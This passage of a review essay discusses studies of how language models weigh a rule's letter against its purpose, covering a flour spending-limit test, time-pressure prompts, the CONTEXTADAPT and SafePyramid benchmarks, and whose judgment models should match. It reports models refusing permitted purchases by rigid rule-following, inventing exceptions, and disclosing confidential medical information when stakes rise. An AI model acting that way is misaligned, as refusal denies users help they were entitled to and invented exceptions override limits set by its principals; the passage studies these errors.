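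The researchers then tested newer and cheaper models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) with different instructions and the rating scale reversed. These changes altered the answers, but letter and purpose still affected them in every condition. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 or higher, with a median of 0.91. Letter and purpose agree in half of the stories, and a model could do well on those without weighing one against the other, so these correlations are less impressive than they look.

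Another experiment used the finding that people rely more on a rule's purpose when they have little time. Telling a model that it has four seconds doesn't change how long it has, so the researchers thought a model that understood rules should ignore this instruction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it. When an act broke only the letter of a rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro called it a violation 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to reflect, a change in the same direction as people's. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also changed their answers as people do, while GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 changed theirs differently.

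Nunes and colleagues count it as a sign of competence when the models ignore the time limit, even though this makes the models less like people. That is reasonable, but in the other experiments they count resembling people as the sign of competence. The unseen stories are therefore much better evidence than the time limits.

### Recognizing the purpose and still refusing

Both lines of research tested GPT-4o. It took a rule's purpose into account when judging whether someone had broken the rule, but it wouldn't spend an extra cent on flour. These results are compatible for several reasons.

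The researchers asked different questions. Someone can recognize that the friend only wanted to avoid overpaying and still think the friend should decide whether to raise the limit. A shopper could normally phone to ask, but the experiment allowed only a yes or no answer. People may have said yes because they were confident of the friend's answer, while the models may have treated the lack of permission as decisive.

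The models also gave considerable weight to the letter of a rule when they weren't asked to act. In the experiment with time limits, Claude 3 Opus judged the rule broken in at least 89% of cases where someone had broken only its letter. A model that won't do anything it judges to break a rule would refuse most exceptions of this kind.

A yes-or-no decision can also hide the influence of purpose. Suppose a model judges the case for obeying a spending limit to be slightly stronger than the case for buying the flour. On a seven-point scale, it can express this with a rating near the middle, but if it has to choose and its answers have no randomness, it will refuse every time. A 100% refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the purpose.

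The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. Fifty answers about flour can't teach a model what an airline's ticket policy is for. If such training also makes the model more flexible about tickets, the relevant knowledge was probably already in the model, and the training gave it more weight. Researchers could test this by asking the same model whether buying the flour breaks the friend's instruction, whether the friend would mind, and whether it would buy the flour.

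### Missing an exception or inventing one

Making a model more flexible is an improvement only if it doesn't start making exceptions where it shouldn't. Two benchmarks from 2026 distinguish this mistake from applying a rule too rigidly.

*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) uses 24 professional and regulatory documents on honesty, confidentiality and autonomy in medicine, law, finance and national security. Such documents often state exceptions to their own rules. For example, a solicitor normally needs a client's instructions, but may act without them to protect a client who can't be reached despite reasonable efforts.

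In one of their scenarios, the client is unconscious in the hospital, a filing is due today, and the solicitor has the authority to make it, so the solicitor should file. In another, the client has missed two calls, but nothing is urgent and the solicitor hasn't tried email, so the solicitor should keep trying to reach the client. A model can err by refusing to file in the first case, where an exception applies, or by going ahead without the client in the second, where none does.

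The 12 models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and several older Llama and Gemma models. They rarely missed an exception (3.5% of the relevant answers) or invented one (1.3%).

This result is much better than the one with the flour, and newer models can't be the whole reason. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 90.8% across the whole benchmark. A more important difference may be that professional codes already contain these exceptions, whereas the friend never said what to do about an extra cent. Rawls would call the exceptions further specifications of the rule, so a model can follow the code without setting any of it aside.

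The low error rates come from only 24 scenarios designed to test exceptions, and no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the reference answers. Three of the tested language models graded the responses, though the responses weren't labeled by model.

In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi changed how much was at stake without changing what the professional rule required. Naming the profession changed scores by only one point, but changing the stakes sometimes had a much larger effect. On honesty in medicine, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the patient had a lot to lose and 8.8% when little was at stake. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30% at high stakes. In both cases, the model was more likely to disclose information when more was at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues found that people also rely less on a general rule as the stakes rise,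 so this may be a human tendency as well as a breach of professional standards.

### Long policies with written exceptions

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a harder task, listing every rule a chatbot had broken across 1,000 conversations. A company may use one model in this way to check whether another, such as a customer-facing chatbot, has followed the company's policies.

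The policies came in three versions. The basic one had about 16 separate rules. The second had about 29, including exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The hardest had about 33 and used invented concepts, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety policies.

In one conversation, a chatbot advises a user about using someone's social media posts. It would normally have to say that its guidance isn't legal advice, but an exception waives this requirement because the user is under pressure from a deadline and an editor. The exception instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves.

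The table shows how often five of the ten leading models listed exactly the right rules. Longer policies offer more chances for a mistake, so the third column gives a model's expected score on the second version if it judged each rule as accurately as before and its errors were independent.

| Model | Basic rules | Expected from length alone | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
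| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 33% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 38% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 33% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 20% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 32% | 19.3% | 3.5% |

The greater length alone could explain GPT-5.5's drop from the first version to the second, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 did worse than length alone would predict. Exceptions made up only about a fifth of the rules in the second version but were the largest source of errors for most models, which is more direct evidence that they are difficult.

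Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the exception that applies to a rule. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy, its score on the second version rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 with the longer policies, although it made little difference when Nunes and colleagues tested the same model on short stories with one rule.

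One common mistake was to invent exceptions. Models noticed a phrase that resembled an exception's condition and overlooked other details showing that the exception didn't apply. Refusing to buy the flour was the opposite mistake, because there the models failed to make an exception. Perhaps a written list of exceptions encourages models to look for one that matches, which they can't do when a policy mentions none. But this is only a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks.

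The scores may also underestimate the models. Other language models chose the answers counted as correct by majority vote, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those answers just over 90% of the time. If 1% of the labels for individual rules were wrong, a perfect model would match the whole list for a 29-rule policy in only about 75% of cases.

### Whose judgment should a model match?

These studies measure models against different standards, so a model can do well by one and badly by another. Jin and colleagues used the majority's view, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used the percentage of people who refused, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used professional codes.

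Matching the percentage of people who give each answer is useful for predicting what people will say, but it is a strange way to make decisions. About 60% of participants would deliver the pizza just outside the limit. A model that copied this percentage would deliver to six out of ten customers at the same distance and refuse the rest. A model that followed the majority would treat them all alike, but it would apply a fixed rule to a case on which people disagree.

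Average opinion may also be the wrong guide to what an employee should do. Most participants would give food stamps to the family that earned a dollar too much, but a real counselor may have no legal power to. Participants risked nothing by saying yes, and all lived in the United States. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may be stricter, and that following rules rigidly may be better when an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people.

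In the flour example, the friend's opinion surely matters most. Researchers could ask people to set spending limits for someone shopping on their behalf, then ask which purchases over the limit they would have wanted. This would test whether a model makes the exceptions that the rule-maker would accept, which may differ from the ones strangers find reasonable.

A company that uses one model everywhere has a further reason to be careful about exceptions. If a single employee delivers a pizza slightly beyond the ten-mile limit, the limit still holds for everyone else. If a model does this for every customer in that position, it has in effect moved the limit. People who use universalization usually have to imagine an exception being made in every similar case, but here the model actually makes it in every such case.
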